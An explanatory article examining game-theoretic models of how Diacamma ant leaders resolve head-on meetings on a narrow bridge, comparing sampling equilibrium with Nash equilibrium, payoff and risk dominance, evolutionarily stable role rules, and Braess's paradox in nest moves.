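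In many meetings, the ants squeezed past each other side by side and both continued their journeys. In all the others, the returning leader turned around and went back to the new nest, while the tandem leader carried on towards it. This happened at both positions of the narrow stretch. Some members of the same group had reported in 2023 that ants resolve such traffic jams by changing what they are doing, but the bridge experiment showed which ant makes the change.

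The article does not appear to say how many meetings this pattern rests on, although the data are public. The number matters because a pattern that "always" held in the experiment may still have exceptions. If all 60 of 60 meetings fitted the pattern, for example, the true rate of exceptions could still be as high as 5 per cent. Some meetings may also involve the same ant or colony, so they may not be independent trials.

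### Benefits, delays and deadlock

Das Bairagya and colleagues model a meeting as a game in which each ant can head for either the old nest or the new one, leaving out cases where the ants pass side by side. Heading for the new nest means carrying on for the tandem leader and turning back for the returning leader.

| | Returning leader heads for old nest | Returning leader heads for new nest |
|---|---|---|
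| **Tandem leader heads for old nest** | All go to the old nest | They walk away from each other |
| **Tandem leader heads for new nest** | Deadlock | All go to the new nest |

Each ant's payoff is a benefit minus a time penalty of α per second. The two ants are moving the same colony, and the model gives them the same benefit. This benefit is b if the follower continues to the new nest and εb, where ε is between 0 and 1, if the tandem leader takes her back to the old one. A deadlock lasts for a time τ and brings no benefit.

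Let l be the length of the path and l₁ the distance from the old nest to the meeting point. The tandem pair walks at speed v_T and the returning leader at speed v_R. Write T for a payoff to the tandem leader and R for a payoff to the returning leader, with the ant's own choice always first in the brackets. T(new, old) is then what the tandem leader gets if she heads for the new nest and the returning leader heads for the old one. The tandem leader's payoffs are:

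- T(old, old) = T(old, new) = εb − αl₁/v_T
- T(new, old) = −ατ
- T(new, new) = b − α(l − l₁)/v_T

If she turns back, it makes no difference to her what the other ant does, because the way home is clear. The returning leader's payoffs are:

- R(old, old) = εb − αl₁/v_R
- R(old, new) = −ατ
- R(new, old) = εb − α(l − l₁)/v_R
- R(new, new) = b − α(l − l₁)/v_R

In the last case she may have to slow to the pair's pace, which would replace v_R with v_T but would not change any of the conclusions below.

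Nobody knows how much an ant values a delivered follower, so Das Bairagya and colleagues argue for limits on b and ε. They assume that b is at least large enough to pay for a trip in each direction:

b ≥ αl/v_T + αl/v_R.

They also assume that a tandem leader, whose job is to deliver followers, should never do better by fetching one and taking her straight home again. Over the whole trip this requires b − αl/v_T ≥ εb − 2αl₁/v_T. The condition is hardest to meet when the ants meet right beside the old nest and b is as small as it can be, which gives

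ε ≤ v_T/(v_R + v_T).

Speeds of 4.0 and 6.5 cm per second give a limit of 0.381. Das Bairagya and colleagues cite the 2017 study for these speeds, but the medians in that study are 4.2 and 6.6 cm per second, which give almost the same limit, 0.389.

Some numbers make the game easier to follow. Suppose the path is the 77 cm of the bridge and the ants meet 20 cm from the old nest. Take the smallest allowed b, let ε be 0.25, and measure payoffs in seconds of walking by setting α to 1. Delivering a follower is then worth 31.1 seconds and taking her back is worth 7.8. If a deadlock lasts a minute, the payoffs, with the tandem leader's first in each cell, are:

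| | Returning leader heads for old nest | Returning leader heads for new nest |
|---|---|---|
| **Tandem leader heads for old nest** | 2.8, 4.7 | 2.8, −1.0 |
| **Tandem leader heads for new nest** | −60, −60 | 16.9, 22.3 |

### Two equilibria, one of them never seen

When both ants in this example head for the new nest, neither gains by changing her mind. The tandem leader would drop from 16.9 to 2.8, and the returning leader would cause a deadlock. The same is true wherever they meet. For the tandem leader, it requires

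(1 − ε)b/α ≥ (l − 2l₁)/v_T.

The limits on b and ε make the left-hand side at least l/v_T, which is never less than the right-hand side. The returning leader's only alternative is a deadlock, which Das Bairagya and colleagues assume at this stage would last indefinitely. It is therefore always a Nash equilibrium for both to head for the new nest.

Both ants heading for the old nest can also be an equilibrium. If the returning leader insists on going there, the tandem leader can only turn back or get stuck. If the tandem leader has already turned back, the ants cannot deadlock, and the follower will end up at the old nest whatever the returning leader does. The returning leader then loses least by walking to the closer nest. If the ants meet in the half of the path nearer the old nest (l₁ < l/2), she carries on, and this outcome is a strict equilibrium. In the example, her payoff is 4.7 if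 she carries on and −1.0 if she turns round.

A meeting near the old nest is thus a coordination game in which the ants need to agree on a destination, and both prefer the new nest. If they meet nearer the new nest, the returning leader does better by turning back whatever the tandem leader does, so there is only one equilibrium. The colonies with the narrow stretch near the old nest are therefore the more informative half of the experiment. None of their tandem leaders turned back, although doing so would also have been consistent with Nash equilibrium.

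### What samplers would do

Das Bairagya and colleagues replace the rational players with ants that sample each action once and keep the better one. They suggest several ways an ant might do this. Before the move begins, most of the first leaders explore the route extensively and meet others coming the other way, so they could learn then how long things take. An ant might also use Osborne and Rubinstein's virtual experimentation, which needs no actual trials. Finally, *Diacamma* colonies have been moving nests for many generations, so natural selection may have produced inherited associations between actions and results. An ant with these associations would behave as if she had sampled the actions herself.

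Let x be the probability that a tandem leader chooses the old nest and y the probability that a returning leader does. Suppose first that they meet nearer the old nest. The tandem leader's possible results are then ranked

T(new, new) > T(old, old) = T(old, new) > T(new, old).

When she tries the old nest she always gets the middle payoff. When she tries the new nest she gets the best payoff if the returning leader turns back, and ends up in deadlock if not. The old nest therefore looks better only if her trial of the new nest ran into a returning leader who would not turn, which has probability y. Her new probability of choosing the old nest is

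x′ = y.

The returning leader's results are ranked

R(new, new) > R(old, old) > R(new, old) > R(old, new).

For her, the old nest can come out ahead in only one way. Her trial of the old nest must meet a tandem leader who turns back, since otherwise it ends in deadlock, the worst result of all. Her trial of the new nest must also meet a tandem leader who turns back, since otherwise it earns the best result. Each event has probability x, and the trials are independent, so

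y′ = x².

The process comes to rest where x = y and y = x². This holds only at x = y = 0, where everyone heads for the new nest, and at x = y = 1, where everyone heads for the old one. These two points are the sampling equilibria. Both are also Nash equilibria, so sampling has not yet ruled out either one, but they differ in stability.

Suppose that both kinds of leader begin with an 80 per cent chance of choosing the old nest:

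| Encounters so far | Tandem leader chooses old nest (x) | Returning leader chooses old nest (y) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 0.64 | 0.41 |
| 4 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| 6 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| 8 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 10 | 0.0008 | 0.0008 |

Each probability of choosing the old nest is squared every two encounters. Repeated squaring shrinks any probability below 1 towards zero, so the ants end up choosing the new nest whenever neither starts out certain to choose the old one. Even from 99 per cent, the probability falls to 28 per cent after 14 encounters and below 1 per cent after 18. Near the other equilibrium, where all ants choose the new nest, small errors shrink quickly. If 5 per cent of each kind of leader choose the old nest, only 0.25 per cent do so two encounters later.

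The old-nest equilibrium is fragile because a rare deviation can make a returning leader switch in two ways. Suppose nearly all tandem leaders turn back and a fraction δ do not. If a returning leader meets one of these while trying the old nest, she gets stuck and decides against it. If she meets one while trying the new nest, she gets the best possible payoff and decides in favour of it. About 2δ of returning leaders therefore switch to the new nest. Tandem leaders who meet them while trying the new nest switch as well, so the deviation doubles in two steps.

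This version of the sampling dynamic revises the whole probability at every encounter, whereas Sethi's works more gradually. In this game, the same equilibrium is stable under both.

Meetings nearer the new nest are simpler. The middle two results in the returning leader's ranking change places, because turning back is now the shorter walk. Her worst result from heading for the new nest is then better than her best result from heading for the old one, and so

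x′ = y, y′ = 0.

After one round of sampling, the returning leader never heads for the old nest, and after two rounds the tandem leader never does either. Sampling and Nash equilibrium make the same prediction here, so these meetings cannot help decide between them.

This analysis assumes that ants try each action once. Das Bairagya and colleagues did not analyse larger samples, but they expect that the model would stop matching the ants beyond some number of trials, because sampling equilibria approach Nash equilibria as samples grow. In their idealised game, where deadlocks never end, two trials of each action are enough to cause this mismatch. Suppose that nearly everyone heads for the old nest and a tandem leader tries the new nest twice. One lucky meeting no longer helps her, because the other trial will almost certainly leave her stuck. Both equilibria are then stable, so sampling no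 longer singles out the new nest. With shorter deadlocks, two samples can still lead everyone to the new nest. In the numerical example, this happens if a deadlock delays the ants by less than about 11 seconds. More sampling would not make the observed behaviour unstable, but the model would no longer explain why the alternative equilibrium is not observed.

### Checking the model against the clock

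Real ants do not stay stuck until they die, and they take some time to decide what to do. Das Bairagya and colleagues therefore asked whether their conclusion survives when a deadlock is short. For meetings nearer the old nest, the rankings that drive the sampling argument hold if

εb/α + τ > l₁/v_T and εb/α + τ > (l − l₁)/v_R.

The first inequality means that a tandem leader prefers turning back to being stuck. The second means that a returning leader does too, even if the tandem leader has also turned back and the benefit is only εb.

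They could read the meeting point and the ants' decision time, τ_d, from the video. They could not measure how long a true deadlock would last, since an ant always gave way or squeezed past. They therefore wrote τ = λτ_d, where λ is the ratio of the hypothetical deadlock's length to the observed decision time. With b at its minimum and ε set to 0.25, they tried different values of λ and found that 0.63 was enough to make both left-hand sides significantly larger than the right-hand sides at the 5 per cent level. They tested this with Wilcoxon signed-rank tests, which compare paired measurements without assuming a bell-shaped distribution.

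For a meeting 10 cm from the old nest, for instance, the returning leader would need 10.3 seconds to walk back the remaining 67 cm. The reduced benefit is worth 7.8 seconds, so the loss from the deadlock has to make up at least the remaining 2.5 seconds. With λ at 0.63, this holds if the ants took about 4 seconds or longer to decide.

Das Bairagya and colleagues repeated the exercise for other values of ε and found that some require no deadlock time. When ε is at its upper limit and b is smallest, εb/α equals l/v_R, the time a lone ant needs to walk the entire path. A returning leader cannot be more than that walking time from the new nest, so the second inequality holds even when τ is zero. At the ants' speeds, the first one does too. This part of the result follows from the assumed limits on the benefits, regardless of how the ants behaved in the video.

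The tests therefore show that the sampling model is compatible with the observed positions and delays for some plausible parameter values. They do not estimate ε or λ from the ants' choices or compare sampling with another theory of how the ants decide.

For meetings nearer the new nest, short deadlocks can alter the rankings in three ways, depending on which ants would rather be stuck than turn back for the reduced benefit. In all three cases, heading for the new nest remains the only stable outcome, but the approach to it can be slow. If only the returning leader has this preference, the equations become x′ = y and y′ = x(1 − x). If both kinds of leader start by choosing the old nest 80 per cent of the time, they would still choose it about 6 per cent of the time after 20 encounters. A record in which leaders always head for the new nest therefore fits this version less well than the others.

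### The follower and other omissions

Das Bairagya and colleagues describe the result as a hint of procedural rationality and, to their knowledge, the first report of sampling equilibrium outside humans. They also take it as evidence against seeing an ant colony as a factory whose workers repeat a programmed task, since a returning leader abandons her trip when circumstances change. They say the ants behave *as if* they were sampling. Nobody observed the sampling itself, and they recommend studying the exploration phase before the move, when leaders could gather the relevant experience.

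The most obvious gap in the model is that it leaves out passing side by side. The narrow stretch was not strictly one-lane, and many pairs of ants squeezed past each other. A fuller game would include squeezing past as a third action for each player, with payoffs for when only one ant tries it, and could have different equilibria. Excluding the meetings in which ants squeezed past is reasonable if they do so whenever they physically can and face the two-action game only when they cannot. If ants choose whether to squeeze past, the remaining meetings are a selected sample.

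The model also leaves out the third ant, the follower. When a returning leader turned back, the three ants usually travelled to the new nest with the tandem leader in front, the returning leader behind her and the follower last. If the returning leader had turned round on the spot, she would have been in front, so one leader must have got past the other. This put the returning leader next to the follower, in the position of a guide. Das Bairagya and colleagues suggest that there may be two games in sequence, first between the two leaders and then between the returning leader and the follower. Alternatively, all three ants may be making a joint decision, which would call for cooperative game theory, where players can act as a coalition.

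Even in the two-ant game, equal sampling is a strong assumption, because an animal is likely to try one action more often than another. A returning leader that has usually managed to walk home has far more experience of carrying on than of turning back. Das Bairagya and colleagues know of no theory of unequal sampling for players of this kind, human or otherwise. They also leave open whether the approach would work for ants that lay scent trails, since in those species the decision about where to go may depend more on the colony than on the two ants that meet.

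## Does the ant experiment need procedural rationality?

Das Bairagya and colleagues describe the ants' behaviour as "consistent with sampling equilibrium but not with Nash equilibrium". The second claim is too strong, because what the ants did is also a Nash equilibrium. One-sample learning improves on the Nash account only by making the other equilibrium, in which both ants head for the old nest, unstable. The case for procedural rationality therefore rests on the absence of that outcome, and its strength depends on whether other accounts would also have ruled it out.

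### Choosing between two equilibria

In the 1980s, John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten developed two of the best-known criteria for choosing between equilibria. One of them, payoff dominance, favours an equilibrium that is better for every player than the alternative. The limits that Das Bairagya and colleagues place on b and ε make the new nest better for both ants wherever they meet, so payoff dominance always predicts what the ants did.

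The usual argument for payoff dominance in humans is that each player can see which equilibrium is better and expects the other to see it too. Ants may not need this reasoning, because selection between colonies could establish the better convention without any individual comparing the two. Only the gamergate reproduces in a *Diacamma* colony, so the interests of two leaders largely coincide, and a colony whose tandem leaders kept taking followers home would spend longer in the open.

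Risk dominance instead asks which equilibrium is safer for players who are unsure what the other will do. In a game with two players and two actions, we work out what each player would lose by deviating alone from an equilibrium and multiply the two losses. The equilibrium with the larger product is risk dominant. Das Bairagya and colleagues did not make this comparison, but their payoffs allow it. The table uses the earlier example's values, including a one-minute deadlock, with losses in seconds of walking:

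| Meeting point | Equilibrium | Tandem leader's loss | Returning leader's loss | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 cm from old nest | Both to new nest | 14.1 | 82.3 | 1,159 |
| 20 cm from old nest | Both to old nest | 62.8 | 5.7 | 357 |
| 7 cm from old nest | Both to new nest | 7.6 | 80.3 | 608 |
| 7 cm from old nest | Both to old nest | 66.0 | 9.7 | 640 |

At 20 cm, risk dominance clearly favours the new nest. At 7 cm it narrowly favours the old one, because the tandem leader now has a long way to go with her follower and gains less by insisting on it. If deadlocks last indefinitely and b is at its minimum, the new nest is risk dominant only when

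l₁ > εl/2.

With ε at 0.25, the boundary is 9.6 cm from the old nest. In the colonies with the narrow stretch near the old nest, that stretch ran from 5.1 to 19.8 cm, so it included the boundary. If ants that met between 5.1 and 9.6 cm still went to the new nest, they were not following risk dominance, at least for these values. Das Bairagya and colleagues recorded where each meeting took place, so they could check this.

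Two of the values are unknown, which weakens the test. The new nest is risk dominant along the entire narrow stretch if a deadlock would last less than about 18 seconds, or if a delivered follower is worth a third more than the assumed minimum, however long the deadlock. Meetings close to the old nest could therefore count against some versions of risk dominance, but they could not distinguish payoff dominance from one-sample learning, because the two make the same prediction throughout.

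### Trying each direction twice

If deadlocks never end, two trials of each action are enough to make the old-nest equilibrium stable. To work out where the ants then end up, suppose each ant tries both actions twice and keeps the one with the higher total payoff, and that deadlocks last so long that a single one outweighs everything else. As before, x and y are the probabilities that the tandem leader and the returning leader choose the old nest, and the ants meet in the half of the path nearer the old nest.

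Heading for the old nest always gives the tandem leader the same middling payoff. Heading for the new nest gives her a better total only if both trials meet a returning leader who turns back, which has probability (1 − y)². In all other cases she chooses the old nest, so

x′ = 1 − (1 − y)².

The returning leader can prefer the old nest only if both of her trials of it meet a tandem leader who turns back, which has probability x². Her two trials of the new nest must also turn out worse. If both of those meet tandem leaders who turn back, they do. If neither does, the new nest wins. The remaining possibility is one good result and one bad one, which together may or may not beat two middling results from the old nest. If they do,

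y′ = x² × x² = x⁴.

If they do not, the mixed case also counts in favour of the old nest, and

y′ = x² × [x² + 2x(1 − x)] = x³(2 − x).

The first formula applies everywhere on the narrow stretch at the ants' speeds when b is at its minimum and ε is 0.25. When ε is at its upper limit, the second formula applies to meetings within about 7 cm of the old nest.

Either way, both equilibria are stable. If a small fraction δ of returning leaders deviate from the old-nest equilibrium, only about δ² of tandem leaders have the two lucky trials needed to make them switch.

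The starting point therefore matters. Under the first formula, if both kinds of leader begin with a 95 per cent chance of choosing the old nest, two-sample ants end up always choosing it, while one-sample ants choose it only about 4 per cent of the time after 12 encounters. If both kinds of leader begin at 60 per cent, one-sample and two-sample ants all end up at the new nest.

The observed behaviour is thus compatible with ants sampling each action once, twice or many times, as long as they did not begin close to the old-nest equilibrium. Sampling once differs only in that it doesn't require this condition. The recorded meetings provide no independent evidence of how often an ant samples each action.

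### What real sampling would look like

To try both actions, a tandem leader has to take a follower back towards the old nest at least once. Das Bairagya and colleagues never saw this happen on the narrow stretch. They include a video showing that a tandem pair can turn round, so inability is not the obvious explanation. The tandem leaders in the recorded meetings were therefore not trying both actions.

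They might have done so elsewhere. The camera covered only the narrow stretch, and the colonies came from the wild, where the ants may have taken part in earlier moves. They seem less likely to have done so while exploring before a move, because an ant exploring alone can learn how long the journey takes, but without a follower she cannot learn what happens when she takes one back.

The starting point also makes it harder to argue that ants learned during the experiment. The most natural first response to a blocked path is to keep going, so every tandem leader heads for the new nest (x = 0) and every returning leader for the old one (y = 1). From there, the one-sample equations that Das Bairagya and colleagues use produce an endless cycle in which both ants turn round and walk away from each other at one encounter and are deadlocked again at the next. The more gradual version of the sampling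 dynamic does reach the new-nest equilibrium, but on the way nearly 40 per cent of tandem leaders choose the old nest.

A simpler possibility is that only one of the ants is choosing. If a tandem leader never turns back with a follower behind her, the returning leader faces an obstacle that will not move and is not really playing a game. Pushing fails and turning round works. Almost any learner would discover this, whether it remembers one result, averages many or stops doing what does not work. An ant that gave up after a while would do the same without learning. According to Das Bairagya and colleagues, the returning leader tried to force her way through for some time before she turned back. This fits the account well, although an ant that had learned something less definite might hesitate too.

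### A rule for each role

An inherited rule to carry on when leading a follower and turn back when alone could produce the same behaviour. The best-known rule of this kind is the bourgeois strategy, which is to play Hawk as owner and Dove as intruder. The same logic applies to any difference that both opponents can recognise. In the recorded meetings, the difference was that one leader had a follower and the other did not.

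*A note on evolutionarily stable strategies in asymmetric animal conflicts* (Selten 1978, published in a journal in 1980) shows that if two opponents always occupy different roles, an evolutionarily stable strategy must be pure. An animal following such a strategy does not choose its actions at random. In lecture notes, Geritz (2011) proves the slightly stronger result that the strategy must be a strict Nash equilibrium.

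Suppose a mutant ant behaves differently only when she is alone, and does exactly as well against the common type as the common type does. The common rule is an ESS only if she does worse than the common type against another mutant. But when two mutants meet, they cannot both be alone. The one leading a follower behaves like any other leader, so the one who is alone does no worse than she would against the common type. Selection therefore doesn't keep the mutants rare, and they can increase by chance. This means a rule cannot be an ESS if some alternative does equally well against it. A mixed equilibrium always has such alternatives, because every action in the mixture earns the same, so it cannot be an ESS.

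This explains why a role-based rule should produce behaviour as uniform as that of the *Diacamma* leaders. It does not explain which ant should yield, because the reverse convention can also be stable. Parker and Rubenstein, in *Role assessment, reserve strategy, and acquisition of information in asymmetric animal conflicts*, add that this requires fighting to be damaging enough. In the ants' game, both ants head for the new nest if the lone ant yields, and for the old one if the tandem leader yields. For meetings near the old nest, both conventions are strict equilibria and therefore evolutionarily stable.

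That conclusion assumes that ants can have a separate rule for meetings near the old nest. Suppose instead that they inherit one rule for the whole path. If leaders set off at random times in steady traffic and walk at constant speeds, they meet equally often at every point along it. In a population where tandem leaders always yield, a returning leader who carries on saves time in meetings near the old nest and loses exactly as much time in meetings near the new one. Under the model's payoffs, she would do just as well by turning back, so the old-nest convention is no longer strict and, by Selten's theorem, no longer an ESS. Returning leaders who turn back can become more common by chance, and once there are enough of them, tandem leaders gain by carrying on. The new-nest convention remains strict.

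A fixed rule that ignores position can therefore single out the observed outcome as clearly as one-sample learning does. The tie depends on meetings being evenly spread. If they happened mostly near the old nest, the other convention would become stable again. Still, the result shows that individual learning is not required to rule out the old-nest equilibrium.

Alan Grafen, a zoologist at Oxford, raised a different objection to conventions based on role. He argued that an animal always in the losing role has no reason to respect the convention if winning contests is important for reproduction. *Diacamma* leaders mostly avoid this problem because they swap roles. A leader who is alone and turns back today will have a follower on her next trip, and she gains from a successful move in either role.

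Roles can coordinate animals as a traffic light coordinates drivers. Economists call an outcome a correlated equilibrium when players act on related signals from outside the game and none would gain by ignoring their own signal. *Strict and Symmetric Correlated Equilibria Are the Distributions of the ESS's* proves that, when roles do not affect payoffs, the evolutionarily stable outcomes in Selten's model are exactly the correlated equilibria that are strict and symmetric. The ants' roles do affect their payoffs, so the theorem does not cover their game directly, but the comparison shows that each animal needs to know very little, just as a driver can stop at a red light without understanding why the other driver has a green one.

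### Right of way in other ants

Black garden ants, *Lasius niger*, have a right-of-way rule that depends on position. Groups of 1,000 workers had to cross a 21 cm bridge to reach a sugar solution. The central part of the bridge was either 10 mm wide or 3 mm wide, which left room for only two ants to pass. In 15 trials at each width, the narrow bridge carried as much traffic as the wide one. Ants about to enter the narrow part stopped for those coming out in 454 of 466 meetings, about 97 per cent. This produced alternating groups that averaged 3.3 ants. The direction of travel made no difference, even though ants coming from the food were carrying sugar in their crops. These counts come from the single busiest trial on the narrow bridge, so they show a strong pattern in one group rather than an established rate for the species.

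*Diacamma* leaders do not seem to use this rule. When a tandem pair meets a returning leader 7 cm from the old nest, the pair has just entered the narrow stretch and has a wide path 2 cm behind it. The pair should give way under the garden ants' rule, but no tandem leader did. Each ant's task appears to matter more than which of them had room to retreat.

Leaf-cutting ants give priority according to load. *Priority rules govern the organization of traffic on foraging trails* describes how *Atta colombica* workers on a narrow trail formed alternating groups of outbound and homeward ants. An ant carrying a piece of leaf led most homeward groups, and the unladen ants behind her did not try to overtake. Following her slowed them down, but they met fewer outbound ants head-on, and the meetings they avoided would have delayed them twice as long.

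*Self-organized traffic via priority rules in leaf-cutting ants* (Strömbom and Dussutour, 2018) tested whether a few rules were enough to produce this traffic. The real trail was 3 metres long and 0.5 cm wide, and the simulated trail was the same length. About a quarter of homeward ants carried leaves. Laden ants had priority over outbound ants, which had priority over unladen homeward ants. An outbound ant that stopped for a laden ant would sometimes also let through the unladen ants behind the laden one. In 1,000 simulations, the average group contained 4.2 ants and the largest 77, compared with 5.2 and 74 in the experiments.

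The simulated ants had no payoffs, memory or ability to learn. The model still produced realistic traffic, except that too many ants travelled alone, which Strömbom and Dussutour attribute to the simulated ants following the rules too strictly. The researchers took the rules and some of the probabilities from the experiment they were trying to reproduce, so the match is not an independent test of where the rules came from. The model's success does show that orderly two-way traffic is weak evidence that individual ants are solving a game.

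Right of way may not require a rule. The closest parallel to the *Diacamma* experiment is *Bi-directional movement characteristics of Camponotus japonicus ants during nest relocation*, in which Wang, Song and colleagues connected an old nest to a new one with a pipe a metre long and 0.8 cm across. When two unloaded ants met, they stopped, touched antennae and then moved around each other. Ants carrying dead nestmates hardly slowed down. Wang and colleagues suggest that a loaded ant has more momentum and that the body in her jaws may interfere with her antennae. If so, she keeps going because meetings affect her less, without any ant deciding to let her through. They tracked 49 loaded ants from a single colony, with only 23 encounters, so this explanation is tentative.

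Argentine ants seem to manage without priority rules. *Experimental investigation of ant traffic under crowded conditions* (Poissonnier, Motsch and colleagues, 2019) describes 170 experiments with colonies of 400 to 25,600 ants and bridges 5, 10 or 20 mm wide. Flow did not fall even when ants covered 80 per cent of the surface, whereas pedestrian and car traffic begins to slow at about 40 per cent. Ants travelling in opposite directions mixed freely, without forming lanes or alternating groups. Each contact delayed an ant by about a quarter of a second, and only 80 of the 7,980 ants tracked individually turned back. Ants also held back from entering a crowded bridge, so some of the regulation took place before they met.

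Some Argentine ants stop in the middle of the bridge for an average of 15 to 40 seconds, depending on the bridge's width. Dobramysl, Garnier and colleagues (2024), in *Argentine ants regulate traffic flow with stopped individuals*, analysed 116 of the same videos and found that a simulation matched the observed speeds only if it included these stationary ants. They then glued eight small pillars to the bridge in place of stopped ants. At low traffic levels, the moving ants walked up to twice as fast as on a bridge without pillars, and almost none stopped. Dobramysl and colleagues conclude that stopped ants confine the traffic to a narrower and more orderly channel. A model that subtracted each ant's own time on the bridge from her payoff, as the *Diacamma* model does, would count standing still only as a loss and miss any benefit to the colony.

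These species settle the same problem by position, by load or without any clear priority. We might expect these differences if each species has evolved habits suited to its own traffic, but they do not rule out learning. *Ants Can Learn to Forage on One-Way Trails* reports that another leaf-cutting ant, *Atta sexdens*, can change how it uses trails with experience, although it normally relies heavily on scent.

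The direction of travel can also affect an ant's persistence when there is no opponent. Prendergast and Harrison (2026), in *Variation in Reflective Flow Explains Speed of Obstruction Circumnavigation*, placed obstacles on the foraging trails of *Atta colombica*. More than half of the ants turned back, and outbound ants were much more likely to do so than those heading home. The study needs repeating with more colonies. But an obstacle has no strategy, so this difference cannot result from a game between two players. Returning *Diacamma* leaders may likewise just give up sooner than leaders with a follower.

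Another possible explanation is that returning leaders on the bridge were responding to the follower as a potential recruit rather than giving way to the other leader. Returning leaders sometimes recruit ants they meet even in an open arena.

### If the sampling is inherited

If critics object that nobody saw the ants sampling, Das Bairagya and colleagues can reply that the process may be mental or even "genetically hardwired". This reply makes the theory harder to refute, but it also weakens the contrast they draw with evolutionary game theory. If ants inherit the association between an action and its result, an ant that turns back because of that association is hard to tell apart from one that inherits the rule "turn back when alone".

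An animal might inherit a procedure for sampling, in which case its behaviour should change when the results change. It might instead inherit the conclusion that sampling would reach, in the form of a fixed rule. It will then keep behaving the same way until selection alters the rule, and the standard test for such a rule is whether it is an evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS).

Inherited conclusions also pose a difficulty because selection usually acts on how well a rule performs over many meetings, colonies and generations, which is much closer to a very large sample than to a single one. With that many samples, the instability that singled out the new nest disappears. The one-sample result would hold only if the ants inherited associations that preserve the randomness of individual meetings instead of averaging it out. Osborne and Rubinstein's idea of virtual experimentation permits this,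 but it needs evidence of its own.

It is more plausible that ants inherit the procedure, since animals generally inherit their capacity to learn. But then we again have to explain when and where the ants did their sampling.

### Experiments that could decide

The most direct test would compare leaders that have never taken part in a move with experienced ones. Researchers could rear workers from pupae in colonies that stay in one place, then record the first move in which those workers lead. If ants inherit the rule, these workers should behave in the usual way at their first meeting. If ants literally sample, these workers should not be able to do so, and some tandem leaders among them should turn back.

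*Naïve ants reach a food source quicker when encountering returning ants* shows how to control the meetings. The researchers isolated 10 to 20 ants while their nestmates established a trail to food. They then prevented more nestmates from leaving and released the isolated ants one at a time, so that each met only returning ants. Control experiments removed the traffic, or both the traffic and the scent trail. *Diacamma* would need a different setup because a tandem leader has to recruit her follower, but researchers could still control whom she meets and how often.

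The ants in the existing videos carry individual marks, so comparing first and later encounters may not require a new experiment. Because the ants always made the same choice, their choices cannot show learning, but the time they took to choose might. If returning leaders push for ten seconds at their first meeting and two at their fifth, they are learning something. It would still be unclear whether they were remembering one result or averaging several.

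Changing the payoffs would help to answer this question. One-sample players respond only to the order of the payoffs, so a longer bridge should matter to them only if it changes that order. Suppose the bridge were 3 metres long and the ants met 10 cm from the old nest, with b again at its minimum and ε at 0.25. The returning leader would then lose less from a deadlock shorter than about 14 seconds than from walking back to the new nest without a follower. With a deadlock that short, her equation would become y′ = x, while the tandem leader's would remain x′ = y. Sampling would no longer draw the ants towards either nest, so inexperienced leaders who start with a mixture of choices should keep mixing. Leaders with a fixed rule should behave as they did on the short bridge.

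Researchers could also test parts of the game separately. They could block a lone returning leader with a small piece of plastic, do the same to a tandem pair, and time how long each persists. If returning leaders give up much sooner, the difference in persistence exists even without an opponent. Researchers could then let two lone leaders meet head-on. A rule based on leading would make no prediction, because neither ant has a follower, and a returning leader who normally turns back to recruit the follower would have nobody to recruit. If she still turned back as reliably as before, that would count against both explanations, and researchers could next investigate whether her direction of travel matters.

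## When the shortest path slows the colony: Braess's paradox in ants

When several paths lead to the new nest, the leaders' choice of path is a game, because each ant on a narrow path delays the others. In March 2026, Das Bairagya and colleagues reported that *Diacamma indicum* colonies took longer to move nests when an extra link gave their leaders a shorter route. The effect is called Braess's paradox, after the mathematician Dietrich Braess, who described it for road traffic in 1968.

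### Forty drivers and a free shortcut

Suppose 40 drivers travel from A to B. One route is a narrow road followed by a wide one, and the other is a wide road followed by a narrow one. A wide road always takes 45 minutes, while a narrow road takes as many minutes as it has drivers. In equilibrium, 20 drivers take each route and everyone arrives after 65 minutes. A driver who switched routes would need 66.

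Suppose a new link joins the midpoints of the two routes and takes no time to cross, so that drivers can take both narrow roads. A narrow road never takes more than 40 minutes, so each driver does best to use both, whatever the others do. When all 40 do so, the journey takes 80 minutes, and a driver who returns to one of the old routes needs 85. A newcomer who tried each of the four possible routes once in this traffic would choose the two narrow roads, so the outcome is a sampling equilibrium as well as a Nash equilibrium.

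The usual explanation for Braess's paradox is that drivers are selfish and disregard the delay they cause to others. This fits ants badly because the leaders of a colony have largely the same interests.

### Two ants and four routes

Das Bairagya and colleagues first adapted the paradox to two-way traffic, with one tandem leader walking to the new nest and another leader walking back. The network has the same shape as the drivers' network, and each ant's payoff is the negative of her travel time. Let t_N and t_W be the times an ant needs to cross a narrow and a wide segment, and let d be the average delay from sharing a narrow segment with the other ant. This delay is the chance of meeting her there multiplied by the time lost when they meet.

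Without the link, two ants on different routes each need t_N + t_W, and two ants on the same route each need d more. Each ant therefore does best by choosing the route the other does not, which is the opposite of a coordination game. The game has two strict equilibria, in which the ants use different routes, and a mixed equilibrium, in which each ant picks a route at random and needs t_N + t_W + d/2 on average.

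With a link that takes no time to cross, two ants who both use the narrow segments throughout need 2t_N + 2d each. An ant who replaces one narrow segment with a wide one needs t_N + t_W + d. Staying on the all-narrow route is an equilibrium if t_W − t_N is greater than d, and it is slower than the old mixed equilibrium if t_W − t_N is less than 1.5d. The paradox therefore requires

d < t_W − t_N < 1.5d.

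If a narrow segment takes 5 seconds, a wide one takes 10 and the average delay is 4, the ants need 17 seconds on average without the link and 18 with it. An ant that left the all-narrow route would need 19 seconds.

The range is narrow, and the condition may not hold for both ants at once. The wide segments were about 28 cm longer than the narrow ones. At the speeds that Kaur and colleagues measured in an open arena, a tandem pair covers that distance in 6.7 seconds and a returning leader in 4.2. The condition then requires an average delay of 4.4 to 6.7 seconds for the tandem leader but only 2.8 to 4.2 for the returning leader. Yet the returning leader gave way in the head-on experiment. The ranges do overlap if we compare the all-narrow route with the strict equilibria instead of the mixed one, because the upper limit becomes 2d. Speeds on a steel bridge may also differ from those on sand.

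### The experiment

The researchers built the network from stainless steel, so that it would not hold scents, and surrounded it with water. The narrow segments were about 20 cm long and the wide ones about 48 cm, lengths found by trial and error because the paradox needs a particular ordering of travel times. Eight colonies, averaging 94 adult females, moved across three versions of the network with at least a day's rest between moves. The colonies took the least time per ant on the network with two mixed routes and no link, more when the only route was all narrow, and the most when it was all wide. Travel times on the narrow segments rose with the number of ants a leader met there.

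Another eight colonies, averaging 98 adult females, then moved across the network with the link in place. Their leaders favoured the all-narrow route, and the colonies took longer per ant than those without the link. This comparison is weaker than the one between the three networks because it is between different colonies, although the two groups were similar in size.

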